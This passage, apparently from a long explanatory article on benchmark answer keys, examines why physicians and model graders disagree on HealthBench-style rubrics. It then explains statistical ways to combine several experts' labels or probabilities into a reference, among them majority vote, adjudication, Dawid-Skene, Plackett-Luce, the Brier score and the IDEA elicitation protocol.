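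The criterion's 15.8% is also mostly not disagreement. It arises because models meet some criteria more often than others, which physicians can agree about. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether the physicians disagreed, instead of which label they gave, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

The 81.8% residual overstates the share of variance due to disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the quality of the individual response, so a bad response that every physician fails also adds to the residual. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. With yes/no labels, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the chance that two of them disagree, or about 0.11. That is 61% of the total variance, including the 2.4% that comes from differences in leniency. So about 59 of the 81.8 points are disagreement over particular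 cases, and the other 23 are differences between responses that physicians agreed on.

Borgohain and Mariathas mostly failed to predict which cases would divide physicians. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement they produced. Physicians disagreed just as much when they seemed to be grading within their own specialty, though this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. Statistical models that used the full text of the conversation, response and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

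### Missing information and medical uncertainty

One predictor did work. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty, and of which kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

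Physicians were more likely to disagree when a conversation was underspecified, meaning that it lacked context or had ambiguous wording. The chance of disagreement was 28.0% for these conversations and 13.2% for those with no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement, which are the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing, were about 0.39 and 0.15 respectively, or 2.55 times as high for underspecified conversations. Medical ambiguity, a form of inherent uncertainty, made almost no difference.

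The physicians were grading responses, not answering the medical questions themselves, so they could agree on a grade while disagreeing about the medicine. For example, two toxicologists who disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer can both mark the criterion "tells the user that the evidence is disputed" as met when a response says that expert bodies disagree. They agree that the question is open, so they also agree that a good response should say so.

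When a question leaves out necessary information, experts may disagree about how a response should handle the gap. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician might accept a response that gives the dose per kilogram. Another might insist that the response should have asked for the weight first.

The result may not apply to medical grading in general. Physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases across the three groups, exactly the rate for HealthBench's "hedging" theme, so the comparison probably covers only that theme. Its conversations test how well a model responds under uncertainty, and physicians would naturally agree that a response there should admit uncertainty. They would probably disagree about a criterion that required the response to recommend one of two disputed treatments. A modest effect is possible even within the theme,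 because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.01 runs from 0.82 to 1.25.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The share can be this small even though the odds of disagreement double, because physicians still agree on 72% of the underspecified cases and disagree on 13% of the others. Knowing a case's category therefore does little to predict whether physicians will disagree on it.

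But 3% is a poor guide to how much disagreement better-written conversations could prevent. If experts disagreed as often on the underspecified cases as on those with no uncertainty, the overall disagreement rate in this group would fall by almost a third, from 19.2% to about 13.3%. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, and that the criteria for the different kinds of conversation are otherwise equally hard to judge.

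### What two graders per case can't show

In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians graded the response. When they disagreed, the data don't show whether physicians in general are evenly divided or one of the two made a mistake that almost all their colleagues would have rejected.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences in interpretation between physicians from each physician's own inconsistency. The inconsistency could be large, given that pathologists who diagnosed atypia repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but they have no data to test this.

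Lasting differences between experts can be the main source of disagreement in other settings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing the scales, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was still between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the scale.

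The experts agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of what an AI model can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a response a 4, the first almost always gave it a 2.

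Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. It seems to me that clearer wording could partly reduce it, since both psychiatrists would probably give the same label on a yes/no criterion such as "states that it is an AI". They would still disagree about how many points the criterion deserved, but only once, when someone wrote the rubric, rather than with every response.

 More specific wording would settle the grading, in other words, but not the question of what a good response owes the user.

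### When a model grader matches the physicians

Model graders often agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In a sample of 3,000 HealthBench cases, Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the labels "met" and "not met" equal weight regardless of how often each occurs. Macro-F1 was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians.

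The choice of measure matters because a grader that marked every criterion as met, without reading anything, would match 77% of the physicians' labels, almost the same as the rate at which two physicians match each other (about 78%). That grader's macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, and GPT-4.1 clearly scores higher.

Even so, matching the physicians doesn't show that the model's judgement is as good as theirs. Suppose each physician gives the profession's usual verdict 85% of the time. Two of them would then agree on only 74.5% of cases, like the toxicologists who were each right 85% of the time. A grader that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each physician on 85%. Simply by being consistent, it would agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, even on cases where the usual verdict is medically wrong.

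Model graders can be very consistent. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, is an often-cited case of a model outdoing clinicians at grading. It used three language models to rate responses for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The intraclass correlation between the models' average rating and the clinicians' average rating was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models could stand in for clinician raters.

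This evidence is weak. It comes from 56 responses, and the clinicians' 95% confidence interval (0.30 to 0.59) falls entirely within the models' (0.10 to 0.69). The models did better than the clinicians on one of the two benchmarks tested and worse on the other. BERTScore reached 0.44 even though it only measures how similar a response is to a reference text, so a score at that level isn't evidence of better clinical judgement than a doctor's.

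The comparison also favours the models, because they were compared with the average of several clinicians, which is more reliable than the single colleague each clinician was compared with. If all the clinicians are equally reliable, a pairwise figure of 0.43 implies that a clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would score about 0.5.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, has a similar problem. It compared nine model graders with labels that physicians had adjudicated. The graders' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, all above the 0.756 for two physicians compared with each other. But the physicians agreed on 75.6% of the labels before adjudication, and each disagreement had to be settled in favor of one of them, so on average each physician matched about 88% of the adjudicated labels. That is probably better than any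 of the models did, although the physicians had an advantage because their own votes helped to produce those labels.

Model graders also disagree with each other. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models the same rubrics and responses from five clinical tasks. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other (67%). GPT-5 agreed with physicians 30% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 28% of the time. The three graders' average scores ranged from 57% to 74%, so the choice of grader could change a model's result by 17 percentage points. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

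A score can also be wrong because the rubric is wrong, even if physicians and models apply it correctly and agree completely on whether the response met its criteria. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected came from HealthBench's original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for stopping the same one.

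### Grading scientific research

There is less evidence from research tasks, but graders tend to agree less when the criteria require more scientific judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI agents on open research problems and compared rubric-based verdicts with experts' views. The two agreed on all 41 judgements about whether a submission had followed the direction a scientist set. Agreement was 80% on major weaknesses and 69% on scientific quality and impact.

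The drop was smaller in physics, where five experts in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) agreed with 81.8% of an automated grader's decisions, but only 75.9% of those linked to a task's essential requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models and experts chose between research plans, and the majority verdict of three models matched the experts' in 69% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.30. Individual models matched the experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether it was clear how to carry it out.

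Graders can find it easier to agree on whether an answer contains a serious error than on exactly how many points it deserves. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which covers fusion physics, pairs of model graders agreed on 60% to 76% of rubric points and on 82% to 88% of decisions about whether an answer contained a critical error. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since two graders are more likely to match on a yes/no decision. Large disagreements still occurred, and one model gave full marks to an answer that the other two scored at 40 out of 100 because of a critical physics error.

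In *ChemExplain* (2026), chemists agreed closely with one another and with a model, but they were rating the quality of benchmark questions that had already passed a screening, not grading answers. Agreement was 0.913 among the chemists and 0.919 between the chemists and the model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The chemists' average rating was 4.53, against an acceptance threshold of 4.0, and the coefficient used, AC2, stays high when most ratings are close together. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the model could tell a good explanation from a slightly better one.

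### Do finer criteria help?

Simpler decisions seem to increase agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, agreement between people and model graders, measured by macro-F1, rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76 when the graders chose between two levels instead of three. Part of the increase is automatic, because removing the "partly met" option removes every disagreement about whether to use it.

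*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports agreement of at least 0.77 between model graders and clinicians, and credits this partly to narrower questions and a fixed order of decisions. The clinicians' agreement with each other was also 0.77, far above the figures for the three psychiatrists. However, the two studies used different conversations and measures, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

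A more detailed rubric doesn't always improve agreement between graders. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) studied essay marking and instruction-following in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Model graders tended to agree more with people when rubrics included examples and added context, and less when rubrics were more complex.

Clearer wording can also make graders agree on the wrong interpretation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five model graders apply existing rubrics, then had one of them rewrite the criteria the five disagreed about most. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement detectably improved. Anyone who revises a rubric should therefore check it against fresh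 expert judgements, because model graders can agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts.

HealthBench's criteria are already yes/no decisions, and physicians still disagree in more than a fifth of cases. Adding context missing from the conversations looks more promising there than dividing the criteria further. In open-ended research, narrow criteria also leave out some of the points experts make. The rubrics in *Into the Unknown* covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts identified but only 89% of their points about scientific quality and impact, and they missed the most in papers where the experts had the most to criticise.

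## How can several expert opinions be combined into one reference?

When experts disagree about an item, most benchmark makers take a vote or ask another expert to decide the reference answer. Statisticians have also developed methods that estimate how reliable each expert is, or that keep the disagreement in the reference. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the experts, which are often unstated.

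### Majority vote

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. It works well when each expert is more likely to be right than wrong and the experts make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often the majority is right on a yes/no item under these conditions.

| Chance that each expert is right | 1 expert | 3 experts | 5 experts | 11 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
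| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

The second row describes an item that misleads most experts, so a larger panel makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. Adding experts makes the majority label a better estimate of what the whole profession would say, which isn't always the right answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a majority label is often used in place of an objective one.

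Equal weights also waste information when some experts are more accurate than others. Suppose three toxicologists classify chemicals as hazards or not, and A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time, so a benchmark maker would do better to use A's answers alone. But it is difficult to find out which expert is the most accurate.

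With more than two possible answers, a panel may not produce a majority. The six dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues could choose from a list of skin conditions. To prevent many of the ties, the most experienced of the six assessed the images again and cast a seventh vote. If that dermatologist gave the same diagnosis both times, that diagnosis won any three-to-three split among the six.

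### Adjudication

Discussion works well when someone has misread the instructions, as one of the Portsmouth hygienists had, or has missed something visible. For example, a pathologist can point to a group of cells that a colleague overlooked.

Discussion can't supply information that nobody has. If a photograph is too blurred to show the edge of a mole, dermatologists can't find the edge by talking about it. They may still agree on a diagnosis because they are required to give one, and the answer key will then contain a unanimous label for an item that none of them could determine. Stutz and colleagues accordingly hold that adjudication generally can't resolve inherent uncertainty.

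Instead of discussing their disagreements, two experts can let a third decide. Suppose two readers and an adjudicator are each independently right on 85% of yes/no items. The two readers disagree on 25.5% of the items, and the adjudicator settles those. The final labels are right 94% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of all three, because the adjudicator's decision is the third vote. This saves work because the adjudicator reads only a quarter of the items. But the adjudicator never sees the 2% of items on which both readers give the same wrong answer.

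An adjudicator with more experience may be right more often, but is still giving an opinion. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) defines a "reference standard", the usual medical term for the reference, as the best available method of telling whether a condition is present. That method may be a senior colleague's judgement of the same unclear image.

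### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were studying mistakes in patients' records, but the method applies to any set of items that several people have labelled.

Dawid and Skene assumed that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. A share π(*k*) of the items has true label *k*. Each expert *m* has a table of error rates, θₘ(*k*, *j*), the chance that the expert answers *j* when the truth is *k*. For yes/no labels, two numbers determine this table. *Sensitivity* is the chance of saying "hazard" when the chemical is a hazard, and *specificity* is the chance of saying "no hazard" when it isn't. Dawid and Skene also assumed that, once the true label is fixed, the experts make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy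 Labels* (2024) classes this as a naive Bayes model, which treats every clue as separate evidence.

Dawid and Skene used a procedure called expectation-maximisation to estimate the experts' error rates and the probable labels when neither was known. The procedure alternates between estimating the labels from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out both steps.

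1. For each item, calculate the probability of each possible true label from the current error rates:

   P(*k*) is proportional to π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, answer of expert 1) × θ₂(*k*, answer of expert 2) × …

2. Update the shares and the error rates, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities:

   π(*k*) = average of P(*k*) over all items

   θₘ(*k*, *j*) = sum of P(*k*) over the items where expert *m* said *j* / sum of P(*k*) over all items

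A researcher usually starts from the vote shares and repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the example of the three toxicologists, suppose 30% of the chemicals are currently estimated to be hazards. A says that a certain chemical is a hazard, while B and C say it isn't, so either A is wrong or both B and C are.

hazard: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0324

no hazard: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0294

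probability of hazard = 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0294) = 0.52

The calculation slightly favours A over the majority. A dataset of only this chemical and three others can illustrate the second step.

| Chemical | A | B | C | Probability of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hazard | hazard | hazard | 0.93 |
| 2 | hazard | no hazard | no hazard | 0.52 |
| 3 | no hazard | hazard | no hazard | 0.07 |
| 4 | no hazard | no hazard | no hazard | 0.01 |

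The probabilities add up to 1.54 expected hazards among the four chemicals, so the estimated share of hazards rises from 30% to 38%. A said "hazard" for chemicals 1 and 2, which account for 1.46 of the 1.54, so A's sensitivity becomes 0.95. By the same method, A's specificity falls to 0.78 and C's rises to 0.97. With these figures, the probability that chemical 2 is a hazard drops to 0.39, so its most likely label changes to "no hazard".

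Four chemicals are far too few for real use, but small changes in the estimates can reverse close decisions in large datasets too. In the original calculation, the answer would also have switched if A were right 89% of the time instead of 90%, or if fewer than 28% of the chemicals were hazards. Even with the true answers for 100 chemicals, a researcher could estimate A's accuracy only to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Recording only "hazard" for this chemical in the answer key would hide how close the decision was, so it would be better to keep the 0.52.

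### How many opinions are enough?

Many benchmarks have two or three opinions per item, which is very few for estimating error rates. If the same two experts give yes/no labels to every item, their answers can combine in four ways. The shares of these four combinations must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns: the share of items that are hazards, and each expert's sensitivity and specificity. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the data equally well, however many items the experts label.

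| Experts who label every item | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Three experts provide just enough data to estimate how accurate each one is, but none left over to check the assumption that they make mistakes independently. A second solution, with every label reversed and good experts rated as bad ones, always fits the data equally well. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the experts are usually right.

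One way around the shortage is to add outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to labels from only two annotators, both language models. It set the starting values from 400 items that people had labelled, and it favoured solutions in which the annotators are accurate. These additions make the calculation possible, but the result then depends heavily on the human labels.

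Rare categories make the shortage worse. If a toxicologist labels 50 chemicals and five are hazards, only those five can be used to estimate the toxicologist's sensitivity. In HealthBench, 186 physicians shared the judging and most cases had exactly two judges, so any two physicians may have judged few of the same cases.

A benchmark maker can also measure an expert's accuracy directly, by mixing in items whose answers a biopsy or a later experiment has confirmed. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 such items. These items should be as hard as the rest, because an expert who does well on textbook cases may not do well on disputed ones.

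### When experts make the same mistakes

The more serious problem is that experts' mistakes often aren't independent. Suppose B and C trained in the same laboratory and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. A works separately and is right 90% of the time. Half the chemicals are hazards. The estimates that best fit their labels are that B and C are always right and A is right only 66% of the time. The method would therefore give every chemical the label B and C chose, with a probability of 100%, even though 30% of those labels are wrong.

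This happens because Dawid and Skene's method estimates each expert's accuracy only from agreement with the other experts, so two experts who repeat each other both appear highly accurate. A simple majority vote would produce the same wrong labels here, but without the false precision.

Partial overlap between experts also reduces what a panel is worth. When a researcher averages *n* opinions and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

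*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, six experts are worth 2.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Toxicologists who all relied on the glyphosate review from 2000 that has since been retracted would have had this kind of overlap, even if they had never met.

In the skin-lesion study by Cino and colleagues, all five networks got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, chance would have produced between zero and three such images. Networks that learn from the same data might well share mistakes, so the more interesting question is whether experienced dermatologists did better on such images.

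Cino and colleagues compared the dataset's labels with the panel's majority diagnosis, wherever the panel had reached one, and found that the two mostly disagreed. The majority matched the label for 49 of 74 control images (66%), but for only 45 of 152 images that all the networks had misclassified (30%). It diagnosed 18 of the 58 difficult melanomas as ordinary moles, and 13 of the 26 difficult moles as melanomas. It didn't recognise any of the 14 difficult basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer.

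Wrong labels in the dataset are a less likely explanation than they first appear. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 images, and examination of tissue under a microscope had confirmed 245 of those labels. Pathologists make mistakes, but they are probably not wrong in seven out of ten cases.

The low kappas on the difficult images also point to shared mistakes, because the dermatologists agreed with one another (0.275) more than their majority agreed with the labels (0.08). If their errors had been random, they would have agreed mainly when they were right, and they would have matched the labels better than they matched each other. They may have reached the same wrong answers because of their training, or because some lesions look like another disease in a photograph.

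With an answer key built from this panel's votes, a model would have been marked wrong for giving the dataset's diagnosis on 107 of the 152 images. The Dawid-Skene model could not have corrected this from the votes alone. These images were picked for being difficult, so the figure is weak evidence about photographs in general. But hard benchmarks are also built from items that models get wrong, and may contain the same kind of case.

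### Ranked diagnoses

Doctors often make a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) used such lists to test a Google system on 3,756 cases, each reviewed by three dermatologists. A voting procedure merged the three lists for each case into one. The merged lists had a reproducibility of 0.73, against 0.62 for individual dermatologists, though a reproducible reference can still be wrong.

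On a subset of 963 cases, the system's first choice matched the panel's 67% of the time, compared with 63% for other dermatologists. Some mismatches came from differences in naming. A clinician who wrote "contact dermatitis" received no credit when the panel had written "allergic contact dermatitis".

Stutz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that system, later examined what the merging had hidden. The vote gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, with tied conditions sharing the weight of their rank. It then adds up the weights for each condition. In one of their cases, six dermatologists looked at a photograph of a skin growth. Applying the rule to their lists gives these results:

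| Condition | Dermatologists who listed it | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) | 4 | 33% |
| Melanoma | 5 | 27% |
| Pyogenic granuloma | 1 | 12% |
| Angiokeratoma | 1 | 12% |
| Four other conditions | | 17% |

The usual evaluation keeps only the top condition, so it treats haemangioma, a harmless growth, as the correct diagnosis, even though more dermatologists had listed melanoma, a cancer. The result also depends on letting some dermatologists give more points than others. One who ranks three conditions gives 1.83 points in total, while one who names only melanoma gives 1. If every dermatologist had the same total, melanoma would come first, with 32% against 30%.

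### A distribution over distributions

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with a range of possible references. They assumed that each case has a set of *plausibilities*, one for each condition, that add up to 1. The dermatologists' lists are evidence about these plausibilities.

They used the Plackett-Luce model of rankings to connect the lists to the plausibilities. The model assumes that a dermatologist draws the first diagnosis at random in proportion to the plausibilities, removes it, and draws the next from those that remain in the same way. If melanoma has a plausibility of 0.5, haemangioma 0.3 and an ordinary mole 0.2, the probability of a list that begins with haemangioma and then melanoma is 0.3 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.21. When conditions are tied, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all the orders that the tie allows.

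A computer then generates 1,000 sets of plausibilities for each case, and sets that fit the lists well appear more often. If the sets differ a lot, there is annotation uncertainty, and more opinions would help. If two conditions are about equally plausible in all the sets, the uncertainty is inherent.

The calculation also needs a *reliability* parameter, which sets how far to trust the dermatologists. The data don't determine its value, so Stutz and colleagues tried several. In the Plackett-Luce version, they raised reliability by counting each dermatologist's list more than once.

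The effect is easiest to see in the simpler version they used for pictures where each person gives one label. Suppose four of six dermatologists say "melanoma" and two say "mole". Leaving aside a small allowance for labels that nobody chose, the results are:

| Times each opinion counts | Average plausibility of melanoma | Chance that melanoma is the leading label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 81% |
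| 3 | 67% | 93% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.5% |

The middle column shows how divided the experts are, which doesn't change with more trust. The last column shows what Stutz and colleagues call annotation certainty. It approaches 100% as trust increases, except when the experts are evenly split, because counting every opinion ten times leaves the split even. Using an ordinary answer key amounts to assuming unlimited trust. In the dermatology data, at least 250 of the 1,939 test cases showed little gain in certainty as trust increased, which suggests that many of them were inherently ambiguous.

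### How far did the scores move?

*Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is the share of the generated references that a model's answer matches, averaged over all cases. In the four-to-two example above, where melanoma ranks first in 81% of the references, answering "melanoma" scores 81% and answering "mole" scores 19%. No single answer can score more than 81%, so a score below 100% may reflect disagreement among the experts rather than errors by the model.

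Ordinary scoring gives a list of three diagnoses full marks if it includes the reference's leading condition. For the photograph of the skin growth, one model listed haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another listed haemangioma, a mole and melanoma. Both get full marks because they include haemangioma, the leading condition. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the first list scores 0.70 because it leaves out melanoma, and the second scores 1. Under a probabilistic version of the weighted vote, they score 0.52 and 0.99. The scores therefore depend on the choice of statistical model as well as the choice of reliability.

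At least a quarter of the test cases had an annotation certainty well below 100%. At medium reliability, a model's top-three accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable references. Lower reliability reduced the scores, and the single-answer references usually gave higher scores. Part of that gap probably arises because Stutz and colleagues trained the models on the same weighted votes, so the models learned to predict the vote's top answer.

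The scores fell much further when a model had to name exactly the two or three leading conditions, and the ranking of the four models changed. How the reference treats the second and third diagnoses could therefore change which model a developer picks.

Stutz and colleagues also showed some of the most uncertain cases to two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and little of it to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it supports keeping the disagreement in the reference.

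Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one treats the experts as independent, so six dermatologists who share a misconception will produce a confident but wrong reference. It also uses a single reliability for everyone, whereas Dawid and Skene estimated each expert's separately.

The two approaches differ most in how they treat a split vote. If six experts are each right 85% of the time and divide four to two on a yes/no item with even prior odds, the Dawid-Skene model gives the majority's answer a probability of 97%, because it treats the two dissenters as mistaken. Stutz and colleagues' method gives that answer an average plausibility of 67%, because it treats the split as information about the case. The Dawid-Skene model suits a clear photograph that two people misread, and Stutz and colleagues' method suits an ambiguous one, but six votes alone can't show which kind it is. The 67% plausibility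 is also not the share of such growths that are melanomas, which only biopsies could establish.

### Modelling individual experts and items

Later methods try to separate weak experts from difficult items. GLAD, which extends the Dawid-Skene model, gives each expert an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

In GLAD, an expert with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness (β) of 1.5, but only 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. The model can therefore account for good experts disagreeing about a hard item, but it can't detect an item that misleads them. For a yes/no item, reversing both the true label and the sign of β leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so an easy item and an equally misleading one with the opposite true label produce the same votes.

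*Who Said What* (2017) trained a neural network to predict each doctor's grading of retinal photographs separately, and then learned how much weight to give each one. This improved the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The method is useful for training a better model, but to show that the weights also improve an answer key, a researcher needs a more trustworthy reference to compare the key with.

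*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes another way to make up for scarce opinions, which is to treat a classifier's predictions as if they came from one more annotator. This is risky in an evaluation, because a model similar to the classifier would be graded partly against predictions like its own. If models and experts tend to make mistakes on the same images, the classifier's predictions are also least independent of the experts' opinions on the images where another opinion is most needed.

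No method works best everywhere, but a benchmark maker can at least check whether the choice of method changes the conclusions. Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker did this for a 2019 competition on grading prostate cancer in *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, and found that how the experts' annotations were merged could affect the results. For endometriosis, where scans, surgery and tissue samples often give conflicting results, *The problem with the 'truth'* recommends soft labels that keep the spread of opinions.

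Such checks require the benchmark maker to publish each expert's answers separately. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, judging each dermatologist against a reference that excludes their own answers. In 318 suitable cases, three dermatologists had all accepted the photographs. But the public data didn't clearly separate their lists of diagnoses, and the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's list in only 78 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists than the 240 left out, so the comparison covers an unusually uncertain part of the collection.

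## What can be done when experts give probabilities instead of answers?

Suppose the ten toxicologists on a panel each think there is a 60% chance that a solvent causes cancer in people at a given dose. On a second panel of ten, six are certain that it does and four are certain that it doesn't. The average probability is 60% on both panels. If the experts vote instead, all ten on the first panel will vote "yes", even though none of them is sure.

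The two panels call for different references and different next steps. A soft label of 60% matches what every expert on the first panel believes, but nobody on the second panel believes 60%, so that reference should keep the individual probabilities. The first panel may have reached the limits of the evidence, in which case a new study would help more than further discussion. On the second panel, at least four people are certain of something false, and it would be worth finding out whether the experts have read different studies, mean different things by "causes", or weigh the same evidence differently.

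### The Brier score

Once the answer to a yes/no question is known, the *Brier score* measures how good a stated probability was:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An expert's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. An expert who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the solvent does cause cancer, each member of the first panel scores 0.16, while the members of the second average 0.40. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.36 and 0.60, so the members of the divided panel do worse on average either way.

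The score gives experts a reason to be honest. If an expert believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards experts for more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose 30% of a set of chemicals are hazards. An expert who says 30% for every chemical is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one chemical from another, and scores 0.21. Another expert says 90% for a quarter of the chemicals and 10% for the rest, and those percentages of each group turn out to be hazards. That expert is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

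### How to ask experts for probabilities

A probability is only useful if the question is precise. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) recommends describing an experiment that would be possible in principle but not in practice. "Is glyphosate carcinogenic?" doesn't describe an experiment, while "If 10,000 farm workers used this product weekly for 20 years, how many extra cases of lymphoma would there be?" comes much closer, but still needs to specify the dose and the follow-up period.

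The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers the Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke methods of organising an expert panel. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. In the Sheffield method, experts first make private judgements, then meet, and a facilitator helps them agree on the probabilities an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.

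The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds discussion to the Delphi approach without asking experts to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Experts research the question and give private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates under code names, discuss the evidence and the wording, and make a second private estimate, which the organisers average across the panel. If discussion changed nobody's mind on the divided panel, the IDEA results would still show six experts against four, whereas under the Sheffield method the experts would look for a single distribution that all ten could accept.

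Under IDEA, experts estimate the probability of an event by giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first discourages them from fixing on one number. For a quantity, such as a concentration, experts also state how sure they are that the true value lies inside their range. The organisers then widen or narrow the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, an expert might put a concentration between 6 and 14, with a best guess of 9, and be 60% sure of that range. To convert it to an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 5 to 15.7.

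Hemming and colleagues describe an exercise in which a group estimated the density of a starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average first estimate was 10.16 because one expert's answer was much higher than the others, which were all 0.5 or less. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Using the median would have avoided most of the original error without discussion, but it wouldn't have revealed why one expert had answered so differently. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), a larger test by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones and that discussion improved both.

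### Predicting exposure to benzene

Exposure assessment is a good field for testing experts' probabilities, because researchers can sometimes measure the answer later. In one study, seven specialists nominated by their peers predicted benzene exposure in the US states around the Great Lakes, among people who didn't smoke or work with benzene. The specialists attended a two-day workshop, then gave their judgements in separate interviews. They predicted six-day average concentrations outdoors, inside homes and in the air that people actually breathed.

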